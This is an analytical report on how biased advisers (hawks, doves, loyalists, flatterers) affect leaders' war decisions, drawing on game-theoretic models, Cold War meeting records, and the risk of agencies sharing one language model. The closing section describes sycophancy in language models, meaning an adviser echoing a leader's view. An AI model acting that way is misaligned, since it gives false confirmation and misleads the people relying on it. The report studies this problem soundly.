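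One side's optimism can be enough to cause a war. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019), either state can start a war, and mutual optimism is never necessary for one. In one example, both sides expect to lose by fighting, but war can still break out because each reasons that an enemy who holds back must be vulnerable. A hawkish agency can easily make one side optimistic. Suppose the only settlement available is an even split. Davis's leader, told only that his army isn't weak, expects 0.55 from war and attacks, even though the opponent would have kept the peace. If he had known that his army was of medium strength, he would have expected 0.40 and kept the peace too.

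### Learning from the enemy's refusal

Vague advice doesn't by itself answer Fey and Ramsay's objection, because they already count what advisers tell a leader as part of his private information. In Davis's example, the opponent refuses 0.15 only if the army is medium, so the leader learns from a refusal exactly what the agency hid. He would then rather offer 0.40 than fight, but in the model his first offer is final.

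Letting the leader make another offer wouldn't solve the problem. If every refusal brought a better offer, the opponent would refuse 0.15 even when facing a strong army, and the leader would learn nothing from the refusal. Slantchev and Tarar make this point about crises in general, noting that weak states have a reason to act tough. They add that when there are more than two possible levels of strength, a refusal may rule out only the weakest, so the leader may still be too optimistic to make an offer that would guarantee peace.

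A leader who doesn't realize that his agency is biased is in more danger. Fey and Ramsay's result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if a leader has ruled out the truth altogether, as he does if he hears "strong" and takes it as certain. He offers 0.15 even when the probability of a strong army is only 0.4, so he goes to war 60 percent of the time and gets 0.58 on average, less than the 0.60 he could have had safely. When the opponent refuses, it doesn't occur to him that his army might be mediocre. He is more likely to think the opponent is bluffing, and if he wants to check, he will probably ask the same agency.

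## Advice against an adviser's known leaning

A leader who already knows which way an adviser leans can give more weight to advice that goes against that leaning. In the cheap-talk model, the hawk's "low" message was the precise one. Similarly, in a simple choice between war and peace, a hawk's warning against war should change a leader's mind more than a dove's.

### What a hawk's warning is worth

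Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a war would be a mistake. His adviser is a known hawk, who warns against war in 50 percent of the cases where it would be a mistake and in 2 percent of the cases where it would not. In 100 cases of each kind, the hawk gives 50 correct warnings and 2 false ones. A leader who hears a warning should therefore raise his estimate that the war would be a mistake from 50 to 96 percent. The hawk endorses war in the other 148 cases and is wrong in 50 of them, so his endorsement should lower the leader's estimate only from 50 to 34 percent.

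A dove with the opposite habits warns in 98 percent of the cases where war would be a mistake and in 50 percent of the others. His warning raises the leader's belief that war would be a mistake to 66 percent, while his endorsement lowers it to 4 percent. Each adviser tells the leader most when he speaks against his own leaning, but he seldom does so, as with this hawk, who warns in about one case in four.

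The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how often the adviser warns against mistaken wars compared with how often he warns against sound ones. That ratio is 25 to 1 for the hawk and about 2 to 1 for the dove. Even if the hawk warned against only 10 percent of mistaken wars, his warning would still raise the leader's estimate of the chance that the war is a mistake to 83 percent, as long as he warned against only 2 percent of sound wars.

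### When a biased adviser beats a neutral one

Randall Calvert argued in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that it can be rational to choose advisers who share one's own leaning, though people who do so are usually suspected of wanting reassurance. He assumed only that advice is imperfect and that the person using it wants the best result he can expect. His argument doesn't require biased advice to be cheaper or more pleasant to hear.

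A neutral adviser might be wrong 26 percent of the time, whether or not the war would be a mistake. A leader who starts at even odds makes the right choice 74 percent of the time by following either this adviser or the hawk. But if the leader already favours war and thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that it is a mistake, only the hawk's advice helps him. Without advice he attacks, and he is right 80 percent of the time. A warning from the neutral adviser raises his estimate of the chance of a mistake to 42 percent, and one from the dove raises it to 33 percent, so he attacks anyway in both cases. The hawk's warning raises it to 86 percent, which is enough to stop him. With the hawk's help he is right 88 percent of the time.

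In this example, the best adviser depends on what the leader would do without advice. If he thought there was an 80 percent chance that war was a mistake, he would do best with the dove, whose rare endorsement of war could change his mind. A leader who put that chance at 20 percent would keep the peace without advice if he considered a mistaken war more than four times as bad as a mistaken peace, so he too should choose the dove. The hawk serves the warlike leader better than a neutral adviser does only if the neutral adviser isn't much better informed. A neutral adviser who was wrong only 10 percent of the time would be the better choice.

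*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) shows that the best choice of adviser reverses when advisers mislead by leaving things out instead of by making false reports. A leader who leans towards war should therefore go to a hawk for opinions but to a dove for documents. Suppose both advisers have only conclusive evidence, which they either show or withhold. The hawk shows 80 percent of the evidence for war and 60 percent of the evidence against it, while the dove shows 60 percent of the evidence for war and 80 percent of the evidence against it. A leader who thinks war is 80 percent likely to be right will attack if he hears nothing, so only evidence against war can change his decision. He chooses correctly 92 percent of the time with the hawk and 96 percent with the dove.

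Few people seem to reason this way. Charness and his co-authors told their subjects how likely a hidden state was to be "green" or "orange", let them consult one of two biased computerized sources, and paid them for guessing the state correctly. Subjects who always chose the source that leaned toward the likelier state were as common as those who chose the better source, even though the better source improved people's guesses about seven times as much as the worse one. In an experiment with 201 Americans, Nunnari and a co-author found that people used a different shortcut. When the source that leaned against the likelier state was the more reliable of the two, people chose it about three-quarters of the time, even when one state was so likely that the other source would have helped them more.

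In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's idea to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's advice can't. She thought this mattered especially to leaders who have to answer for their mistakes.

### An adviser the leader can follow both ways

Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, gives reasons for a warlike leader to appoint a milder hawk rather than the most extreme one, even though an extreme hawk's warning against war would be almost conclusive. In his model, a foreign government decides whether to provoke the leader's country, and the leader then fights or concedes. The appointee knows whether fighting is in the national interest, while the leader has only a rough idea. A hawkish appointee recommends every fight that is in the national interest and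 some that aren't, so if he advises conceding, the leader can be certain that he is right.

The difficult case is a hawk who recommends fighting when the leader's own judgement is against it. Suppose that half of all provocations warrant a fight and that the leader's judgement is right 70 percent of the time. The leader should follow the hawk as long as the hawk recommends fighting in less than 43 percent of the cases that don't warrant it. If the leader's judgement is right 90 percent of the time, the limit falls to 11 percent. Malis concludes that experienced leaders have less use for biased advisers, because nobody would expect such leaders to follow the advice.

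Other governments are deterred by their expectation that the leader will fight. With a neutral appointee, the leader in this example fights after half of all provocations. With a hawk who recommends fighting in 40 percent of the cases where it is unwarranted, he fights after 70 percent. If the foreign government loses 1 when the leader fights, and the prize is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to it, the hawk reduces the chance of a provocation from 50 to 30 percent. The overall chance of war falls from 25 to 21 percent, but there is now a 6 percent chance of a war that the leader would have avoided if he had known the facts. He gains from appointing the hawk only if he loses more than 0.3 from each provocation, where the right decision in a crisis is worth 1.

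A more extreme hawk would undo this deterrent effect. If the adviser recommended fighting in half of the cases where it was unwarranted, the leader would follow the advice only when his own judgement agreed. The leader would then fight after about 43 percent of provocations, so foreign governments would have less to fear from him than if he had hired a neutral adviser. In Malis's model, leaders therefore always choose someone whose advice they can follow whether it is to fight or not.

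Appointees also affect public approval. Voters in the model can't tell whether a leader is a moderate, who fights only when war is warranted, or an extremist, who always fights or never does. An independent appointee can help them tell by resigning publicly when the leader ignores good advice. James Mattis resigned as Donald Trump's defence secretary over the withdrawal from Syria and published a letter explaining their differences. William Perry considered resigning over the expansion of NATO but stayed, because he thought Bill Clinton had given him a fair hearing. Malis argues that a resignation like Mattis's is informative because an appointee who still expected the leader to listen would have more to lose by leaving.

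The threat of such a resignation can push an extreme dove into fighting when he should, which strengthens deterrence. It can also restrain an extreme hawk, which weakens deterrence. Either way, extremists begin to act like moderates, so voters find it harder to tell the two apart. Malis proves that if a leader starts with a neutral and completely loyal appointee, any small change in bias or loyalty that improves deterrence leads to worse decisions, less informed voters, or both.

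The model predicts that neither kind of leader will choose a dovish appointee, and that dovish leaders will choose independent ones more often than hawkish leaders do. Malis compared this with the parties of defence ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021:

| Defence minister | Under leaders from dovish parties | Under leaders from hawkish parties |
|---|---|---|
| From the leader's own party | 41% | 64% |
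| From the opposite camp | 24% | 9% |
| Without a party | 19% | 6% |

The pattern is even stronger in the United States, where Republicans ran the Pentagon for nearly half of the 37 years that Democratic presidents held office after 1947. No Republican president chose a Democrat for the job. In the cross-national data, leaders facing re-election within two years chose more ministers from their own party. Malis attributes this to voters giving a leader less credit for moderation when they think an independent minister talked him into it.

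These figures describe who was appointed, not what advice they gave. Malis also acknowledges that many of the ministers owed their posts to coalition bargaining. Party is a poor guide to loyalty, too. Robert McNamara, a Republican and a hawk, served Kennedy and Johnson so faithfully that he labelled his memos "draft recommendations" and rewrote them to match the president's decisions. Chester Bowles, a Democrat in Kennedy's State Department, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion, leaked his memo to the press after the invasion failed, and lost his post.

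### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Calvert's advisers have no aims of their own. They make recommendations at fixed rates, and the leader only has to interpret them. Kydd (2003) asked in *Which Side Are You On?* what happens when the person giving a warning can choose to lie. His model is about mediators, though he grants in a footnote that it seems to describe an adviser.

A mediator often tries to prevent a war by telling one side that the other will fight unless the first side makes a concession. Kydd points out that a mediator who cares only about peace would say this whether or not it was true, so neither side has reason to believe her. To be believed, she has to care enough about the listener's interests that she would also tell him when he could safely demand more.

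Fearon's example of the reluctant and resolute opponents shows how much a mediator must care about A's share to advise him honestly. A can demand 0.6, which any opponent accepts, or 0.8, which a resolute one refuses. The two kinds are equally likely, and the mediator's information about which one A faces is right 80 percent of the time. A war would harm her and A by 0.1 each. If she thinks the opponent is reluctant and tells A so, he will demand 0.8, with a 20 percent risk of war. She prefers this to lying, which would lead A to make the safe demand of 0.6, only if A's share matters to her at least a seventh as much as it matters to him. Kydd's model also puts an upper limit on her bias, because a mediator who minds concessions far more than the listener does would hide from him that his enemy was ready to fight.

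Kydd contrasts two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if it had been false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Russia was Serbia's friend, and Milošević gave in. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for more than two months, and Kydd cites a scholar who doubts both that Russia was still on Milošević's side and that the threat of invasion mattered.

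By this report's definition, Kydd's neutral mediator is a dove, because she would accept a worse deal than the listener would to avoid a war. Her warning is weak for the same reason a dovish adviser's is. Kydd's conditions also include an upper limit, which rules out an extreme hawk. The best person to bring a leader bad news is therefore someone whose aims are close to his own.

Later work limits the result to this one task. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that a mediator who favours one side cannot help persuade two enemies that they can trust each other. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that mediators from democracies may also be credible, because a free press is more likely to expose their lies.

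### Hawks who make peace

A leader who hears a hawk warn against a war wants to know whether the war is a mistake. Voters draw a similar inference when a hawkish president makes peace, but they learn something about the president.

Malis's model, which here follows the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, can illustrate this. Suppose voters think there is a 75 percent chance that a president is a moderate, and that fighting is warranted half the time. If a president from the dovish party concedes, he may be a moderate who judged the case correctly or an extremist who never fights, so the chance that he is a moderate falls to 60 percent. If a president from the hawkish party concedes, he must be a moderate, because an extreme hawk would have fought. This is the logic behind the saying that only Nixon could go to China. In practice the signal is weaker, since an extreme hawk who wants to be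 re-elected may make peace to look moderate.

Survey experiments support the basic idea. In work that Malis summarizes, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks compared how Americans react when hawkish and dovish leaders seek conciliation with a foreign adversary. Respondents disapproved much more of the doves. They tended to see a hawk who sought conciliation as a moderate and a dove who did the same as an extreme pacifist. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck found that independent voters judged Democratic presidents harshly for staying out of a conflict and rewarded Republican presidents for it. These experiments measure reactions to imaginary presidents, so they provide little evidence about whether a real president would trust a hawk who advised him against war.

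Such reactions can also tempt a leader to act against his own information. In an appendix to his model, Malis (2023) describes how a dovish leader may fight, or a hawkish one concede, because voters will like him for it.

### Ball, Clifford and Powell

George Ball, the US under secretary of state, argued against escalation in Vietnam in a long memorandum of October 1964 and again in the summer of 1965, when he urged President Johnson to cut his losses. Johnson listened to him at length and then sent 50,000 more troops. By that time Ball's colleagues regarded him as the administration's devil's advocate, so everyone knew what he would say. His opposition alone would have given a leader who was already 80 percent sure that fighting was right little reason to change course. The arguments in his memorandum could still have persuaded such a leader, because their value didn't depend on who had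 written them.

Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer and friend of Johnson's, gave him the same advice in 1965. Clifford had helped Truman draw up a hard line against the Soviet Union and had no reputation as a dove, so his warning should have carried more weight than Ball's. Johnson rejected it too. Clifford then supported the war for more than two years, and Johnson made him defence secretary early in 1968. After the Tet Offensive, the generals asked for about 206,000 more troops. Clifford questioned them, found they could not say when or how the war would be won, and turned against the request. On 31 March Johnson announced that he was restricting the bombing of North Vietnam and wouldn't run for re-election.

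The second episode is the best of these examples of a hawk's warning that worked, but Johnson was under other pressures in the same weeks. He had done badly in the New Hampshire primary, the dollar was under strain, and most of a group of senior former officials who had backed the war told him to start getting out. Several of them had also been hawks, so their change of mind may have mattered as much as Clifford's. Johnson also knew about Clifford's advice in 1965, which should have made Clifford's opposition in 1968 less surprising to him.

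In August 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell warned George W. Bush that if he invaded Iraq, he would become responsible for the whole country. Powell was a retired general, but he was known for his caution, and in 1990 he had wanted to give sanctions against Iraq more time. Bush took his advice to go to the United Nations first, but still invaded in March 2003.

Powell's endorsement probably had more effect than his warning. In February 2003 he presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, and people who knew him as reluctant to go to war had reason to think the evidence was strong. If he had been the dove in the first example and had spoken his own mind, his endorsement would have reduced a listener's belief that the war was a mistake from 50 to 4 percent. But Bush had already told Powell that he was going to war, and Powell was speaking as a loyal member of the government.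 Much of the intelligence he presented was also false. Advice against a known leaning is only valuable if the adviser is free to keep quiet and his facts are sound.

### Reasons to doubt the warning

Leaders can misread which way an adviser leans. *Hawkish leaders and foreign policy* (2025) notes that scholars and journalists constantly use the word "hawk" but very few studies have examined what it means. Suppose the leader in the first example should allow a 30 percent chance that his supposed hawk is really a dove. The adviser's warning then justifies 80 percent confidence rather than 96. A leader who consulted a language model would have the same problem, because he would have to know its trained values to recognize advice that ran against them.

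Richard Betts found in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) that American military advisers were no more eager than civilians to start using force, although they wanted to use more of it once fighting began. A president who assumes that generals like war will therefore give too much weight to a general's advice against it.

An officer may also warn against a war to protect his service. He may worry about casualties, worn-out equipment or a long occupation that takes money meant for new weapons. Suppose these concerns make him oppose a quarter of the wars that would be right for the country, while he still warns against half of the mistaken ones. His warning then raises the leader's belief that the war is a mistake from 50 to only 67 percent, hardly more than the dove's warning did. The concerns may be reasonable, but the leader needs to know whether the officer thinks the war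 is bad for the country or only for his service.

Advisers may shade their advice because they know how leaders interpret it. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) models an adviser who wants the decision-maker to trust him again later. Suppose a leader thinks his adviser is equally likely to be neutral or a hawk who always endorses war, and that a neutral adviser, if honest, would endorse war half the time. A warning would then prove that the adviser isn't a hawk, while an endorsement would raise the probability that he is one from 50 to 67 percent. A neutral adviser who thinks war is right therefore has a reason to warn against it, so that the leader will believe him in the next crisis.

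If the neutral adviser warns against war in 40 percent of the cases where war is right, a warning makes the leader only 71 percent sure that war is a mistake, rather than certain. If he warns every time, his advice contains no information. Morris shows that this can happen even when the adviser wants exactly what the leader wants. The adviser lies only because he expects his advice to matter later, so one who is about to retire has less reason to lie. The problem also doesn't arise in the same form when the leader is already certain of the adviser's leaning, because another endorsement of war can't then damage the adviser's reputation.

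## Several advisers with different biases

A leader with one biased adviser can only guess how much that adviser is exaggerating. A second adviser who knows the same facts could expose the exaggeration, but only if he has a reason to.

### A hawk and a dove

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a leader who consults two biased experts, one after the other. The leader always gains by consulting both if their biases run in opposite directions, but never if they run in the same direction.

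Adding a dove to the earlier examples can show why. The hawk wants 0.1 more force than the leader, the dove wants 0.1 less, and both know exactly how much force the facts warrant. The hawk names a figure, and the dove may answer with a lower one. The leader believes the hawk unless the dove's figure is at least 0.2 lower, in which case he believes the dove.

If the facts warrant a force level of 0.6 and the hawk says so, the dove would prefer 0.5. But the leader would accept no counterclaim above 0.4, which is as far from 0.5 as 0.6 is, so the dove gains nothing by objecting. If the hawk claims 0.7 instead, the dove can answer 0.5 and get exactly what he wants. The hawk therefore tells the truth, because exaggerating would get him less force.

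The rule stops working when the facts warrant less than 0.2, because the dove has no figure low enough to name. The hawk then says only that little force is needed, and the leader chooses 0.1. His expected loss is about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when he had only the hawk. A much more extreme hawk would do no extra damage, since the dove would still correct him. Krishna and Morgan prove that the leader can't learn everything if each adviser speaks only once, though he may if they can rebut each other in a longer debate.

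A second hawk would not help here if he spoke after the first, because he would be glad to hear the first one exaggerate. If the two report separately, the leader can act on the lower figure, so neither hawk gains by exaggerating when the other is honest. But two hawks who can talk beforehand will agree to add 0.1 each, and many advisers meet before they see the leader.

The result also changes if the leader has to hand the task to one of the experts. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* shows that a second expert can then help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and that the leader prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

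### Questions with several parts

War plans involve more than one choice, which can make it easier to learn from biased advisers. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that when a question has several dimensions, a leader can generally learn everything two advisers know, however far their aims are from the leader's.

Suppose a president must decide how much to bomb and how many ground troops to send. His air force chief wants more bombing than he does, and his army chief wants more troops, but each shares the president's aims on the other decision. The president can ask the air force chief about troops and the army chief about bombing. Neither then has a reason to mislead him, even if he is fanatical about his own service.

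Each chief can be biased about more than one issue. If the airman also wants a few more troops, the president can ask each chief about the mix of bombing and troops that the other is biased about. This works as long as the two chiefs' biases don't point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. Battaglini's proof for the simplest case also assumes that the advisers report at the same time.

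The example shows two practical problems with the idea. The president would ask each chief about the subject that chief knows less well. Also, officials who want more bombing often want more troops, so their biases fall close to a single scale from dove to hawk.

Other assumptions also fail in real cabinets. Advisers are often wrong, and in the hawk-and-dove example, a dove who honestly underestimated the danger by a wide enough margin would overrule a hawk who had judged it correctly. The leader also has to know how biased each adviser is, and the advisers have to believe he will stick to his rule. The advisers must care only about the decision at hand, whereas real ministers trade support on one issue for support on another and worry about how their advice will look if it leaks.

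### When a loyalist spoils the expert's advice

Migrow and colleagues drop the assumption that advisers know all the facts. In their model, the leader and the advisers each have one imperfect clue about the right decision. One adviser has aims close to the leader's but a less reliable clue than the other, who is more biased. Consulting each adviser is a burden for her, and neither hears what the other says.

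Adding the loyal adviser can make the expert dishonest. Each clue points either up or down. If the leader combines two equally good clues, her own and the expert's, reversing the expert's report moves her decision by 0.25. An expert who wants her decision to be 0.11 higher won't lie, because the lie would leave it 0.14 too high, which is worse for him than 0.11 too low. When the loyal adviser adds a third equally good clue, reversing the expert's report moves the decision by only 0.20. The lie then leaves the decision just 0.09 higher than the expert wants, so he tells it.

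With only her own clue, the leader's expected loss is 0.056. One honest expert reduces it to 0.042, and a second, equally informed honest adviser would reduce it to 0.033. If she can't get honest advice from both, she should keep the expert and send the loyalist away, provided advice doesn't cost too much. The expert lies even when he is alone with her only if his bias exceeds 1/8, in which case she should dismiss him and bring the loyalist back.

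Migrow and colleagues use this to interpret changes of government. Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, despite their differences over Iraq. Boris Johnson instead gave the central role to Dominic Cummings, who shared his aims on Brexit. The researchers say Cummings had no policy experience and argue that his presence kept other advisers from speaking honestly. But Cummings could also dismiss people, and did, so fear of losing their jobs would explain the advisers' silence at least as well as a calculation about how much one report would influence the prime minister.

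In this model, opposite biases don't have the advantage that Krishna and Morgan found, because neither adviser can contradict the other's clue. Migrow and colleagues suspect that their result would reverse if advisers cared about their reputations, because a leader with several advisers could then check their reports against each other.

### Hawks in American meetings

The models disagree about whether adding an adviser helps, but in all of them advisers' leanings affect what the leader does. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. About 30 percent were formal meetings of the National Security Council, which brings together the president's main foreign policy and defence officials, and the rest were informal.

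The researchers needed to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was without relying on the advice he gave. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the American foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions about the use of force. They trained a computer program to predict the answers from facts such as a person's party, decade of birth, education and military or diplomatic career. They then used it to score each president and adviser, and adjusted the scores because Democrats had been the more hawkish party in the early Cold War.

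These scores are rough, because two officials with the same party and similar careers get similar scores even if one privately hates war. Still, the scores predicted what officials recommended. In a sample of 425 meetings, officials at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than officials at the 20th. Hawks who warn against force are therefore the exception, and the argument about advice that goes against an adviser's known leaning depends on this.

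The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings, and 702 were conflictual. Conflictual decisions ranged from threats and higher military spending to the use of force, so most fell far short of starting a war. The researchers averaged the advisers' scores in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more often.

| Whose hawkishness varies | Conflictual decisions per meeting at the lowest value | At the highest value |
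|---|---|---|
| Advisers, weighted by how often they spoke | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| The president | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The expected number of conflictual decisions is three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers as with the most dovish. Few presidents face a choice between such extremes, so replacing one adviser would usually matter much less. The president's own score made no detectable difference. But the data include only eight presidents, so this is weak evidence that presidents' views don't matter.

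Advisers weren't assigned to meetings at random. A president who already wanted to act tough could have invited hawks, and hawks may have talked more on days when the news supported their views. Jost and colleagues therefore accounted for each meeting's agenda and compared meetings under the same president. They also ran an analysis without the meeting records, using each month's most senior officials, whom a president can't easily leave out. The United States entered more militarized disputes in months when those officials were more hawkish. Presidents also didn't simply hire people like themselves, since hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them.

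These checks make it unlikely that who was invited explains the whole pattern. But they can't rule out that a president who has already decided on a harder line replaces a dove with a hawk before acting on it. Comparing decisions before and after advisers died or fell ill would be closer to an experiment, since presidents don't choose when that happens. Even if hawks do cause tougher decisions, the figures don't show whether they misled anyone, since a president might follow a hawk because the hawk was right.

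Jost and colleagues expect their findings to apply less well to dictatorships, where advisers may be punished for disagreeing, and to leaders who exclude advisers from discussions or won't listen to them.

### What each department knows

Schub, who also worked on the study of American meetings, had earlier compared what different departments told presidents in 61 Cold War crises. He sorted 475 passages by hand into military and political ones, then used them to train a program to sort each department's advice in each crisis. He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

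State Department officials were about 60 percent more likely than other officials to give mainly political advice, such as on the enemy's domestic divisions or willingness to fight. They also used about 12 percent more words expressing uncertainty. That gap grew to 38 percent when diplomats talked about politics and defence officials talked about military matters. In 1965, for example, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the Dominican Republic, while a senior diplomat warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain."

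The departments differed much less in what they recommended. The civilians at the Pentagon took the more aggressive position in 30 percent of the crises, and the State Department in 25 percent. In the rest there was no real difference. This seems to conflict with the larger study, in which each additional defence official at a meeting was associated with about 14 percent more conflictual decisions, and each additional intelligence official with about 38 percent more. But presidents are more likely to call in such officials when force is already on the agenda, so their presence may result from a tougher policy rather than cause it. Schub also left uniformed officers out of his comparison of recommendations.

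A leader who shuts out a department may therefore lose a kind of knowledge even if the remaining advisers hold the same range of views. Schub gives the example of George W. Bush, who limited the State Department's part in planning the 2003 invasion of Iraq. As coalition troops entered Basra, Bush reportedly asked why the people weren't cheering. The American assessments that proved most wrong concerned Iraqi public opinion, sectarian divisions and the ability of Iraqis to govern after Saddam Hussein.

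He might have ignored the diplomats even if he had heard them, and Iraq is outside the period Schub measured. Counting words also can't show whether the diplomats' doubts were justified. But without diplomats, a president hears less about politics, and what he does hear about it comes from people who express fewer doubts, so this lack of information could make him more confident.

### Arranging disagreement

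In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system for bringing a leader different knowledge as well as different opinions. Officials who really disagree argue their cases in front of the president, who then decides. Because the best-connected official might win whatever the merits of his case, George wanted the contestants to have comparable information, staff and influence, and enough time to argue. A neutral official, called a custodian, would strengthen the weaker side and bring in missing views. The custodian should not promote his own policies, although many national security advisers have done so.

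The formal models partly support this. Krishna and Morgan's result favours opposed advisers who can answer each other, but Migrow and colleagues warn that each adviser may become less honest as the number of advisers grows.

John Burke and Fred Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), the best-known historical comparison, examines two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954 Dwight Eisenhower heard organized debate among his advisers and stayed out of the war. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson had a much less orderly system and escalated. The contrast fits George's theory, but two cases can't separate the effect of organized debate from other possible causes. Eisenhower had commanded armies and needed less help in judging generals, Britain had refused to join him, and congressional leaders had made their support depend on allies joining.

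In a sample of 258 meetings, Jost and colleagues found some debate in 64 percent, and about a third of the presidents' remarks asked for information or advice. But the president decides who takes part. Johnson kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation, and no custodian could have prevented it.

Leaders who lack a real dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate. Since he would oppose any plan, he can help only by finding arguments or facts that the others missed. Experiments suggest that he sometimes does. Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 review and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate's critique than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

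Real dissent, however, seems to work better than assigned dissent. Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared them in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups with a member who sincerely disagreed came up with more and better ideas than groups with a member who had been told to disagree, even when the role-player believed what he was saying. These were small groups without careers or lives at stake, so the difference may not be the same size in a cabinet.

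A devil's advocate can also make a leader feel that he has considered the alternatives when he hasn't. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the Johnson White House, wrote in 1968 that this happened with George Ball, although Ball sincerely opposed escalating the war in Vietnam. Ball's colleagues invited him to state his objections from time to time. Afterward he felt he had done his duty, they felt they had been fair, and the escalation continued.

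After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. That failure shows that a leader can't assume an official critic will be heeded, but it doesn't prove the unit useless, since nobody counts the mistakes such a unit prevents.

### Several agencies, one language model

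All these remedies depend on different advisers bringing different information or judgement. Agencies that use the same language model may not do so, even if they submit separate reports.

Suppose three agencies are each right 70 percent of the time about whether an enemy is bluffing, and a leader starts at even odds. If the agencies judge independently and all say the enemy is bluffing, the leader can be 93 percent sure. If all three repeat the answer of one model that is right 70 percent of the time, he should be only 70 percent sure, because he has heard one opinion three times. If they repeat the model's answer in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, he should be 76 percent sure when all three say the enemy is bluffing. A leader who doesn't know about the shared model will still feel 93 percent sure.

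The mistaken report about a Chinese ship's cargo, described earlier, shows how this could happen. If a second agency had checked the report by asking the same chatbot, it might have received the same wrong answer, leaving the officers preparing to board with two mistaken reports that agreed. The War Department's GenAI.mil platform offers the same few commercial models to all the armed services, so such an accident could happen, though no public evidence shows that one has misled a leader.

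Using models from different companies would help only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

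Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the test questions had known answers, unlike the question of whether an enemy is bluffing. The overlap in the models' errors could be smaller or larger in intelligence work. It would be worst where the public record that all the models learned from is wrong, for example because a government has hidden its weakness.

A shared model can also remove the differences in bias that make several advisers useful. If a hawkish general and a dovish diplomat both start from the same model's summary, neither may notice a fact the summary left out, and each will be less able to catch the other exaggerating. The leader would need to know which model each agency used, at what stage, and what evidence the agency had from other sources. An ambassador's own conversation with a foreign minister would count as a second source, unlike an embassy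 cable that a model had drafted from the same newspapers as the summary.

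## Advisers who repeat the leader's own view

Most of the biased advisers described so far wanted a different policy from the leader's. Others mainly want his approval, so they tell him what he already believes. This tendency is called agreement bias, and researchers who study language models call it sycophancy. Even an adviser who wants exactly what the leader wants may tell him he is right when he isn't.

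A leader can correct for a hawk's bias more easily than for a flatterer's. A known hawk exaggerates in one direction, so the leader at least knows which way to adjust. Suppose a flatterer reports the midpoint between the estimate the facts warrant and the leader's own. If the facts warrant 0.4, the flatterer says 0.5 when the leader thinks 0.6, which is too high, and 0.3 when the leader thinks 0.2, which is too low, so no fixed correction works in both cases.

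A leader could double the flatterer's report and subtract his own guess, which gives 0.4 in both cases, but only if he knew exactly how far the flatterer shifts his report and what the flatterer thinks the leader believes. If the adviser only repeats the leader's guess, the report gives the leader no new information. The adviser's past record may not help a new leader either, because someone who sounded hawkish under a warlike president may sound dovish under a cautious one.

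### How an echo creates confidence

Suppose a leader's hunches about whether an enemy is bluffing are right 70 percent of the time. His adviser has separate information that is right 80 percent of the time, and the enemy bluffs in half of all crises. In 100 crises, the hunch and the information are both right in 56 and both wrong in 6. The adviser's information alone is right in 24, and the leader's hunch alone is right in 14.

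An honest adviser agrees with the leader in 62 of the 100 crises, and both are right in 56 of those, so his agreement should make the leader about 90 percent sure. When they disagree, the adviser is right 63 percent of the time, so the leader should follow him. An adviser who only repeats the leader's view agrees in every crisis, so his agreement gives the leader no information about whether that view is right.

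| | Honest adviser | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| How often the adviser agrees with the leader | 62% | 100% |
| How often they are right when they agree | 90% | 70% |
| How often the leader ends up right | 80% | 70% |

A leader who mistakes an adviser's repetition of his own view for independent confirmation feels 90 percent sure in every crisis, though he is right in only 70 percent of them. This can be worse than having no adviser. Suppose he attacks only if he is at least 85 percent sure that the enemy is bluffing. Without an adviser, he is never that sure, so he never attacks. With an honest adviser, he attacks when they both think the enemy is bluffing, which leads to a mistaken attack in 3 of the 100 crises. With an adviser who repeats his view and whom he believes to be independent, he attacks whenever he himself thinks the enemy is bluffing, and he does so mistakenly in 15.

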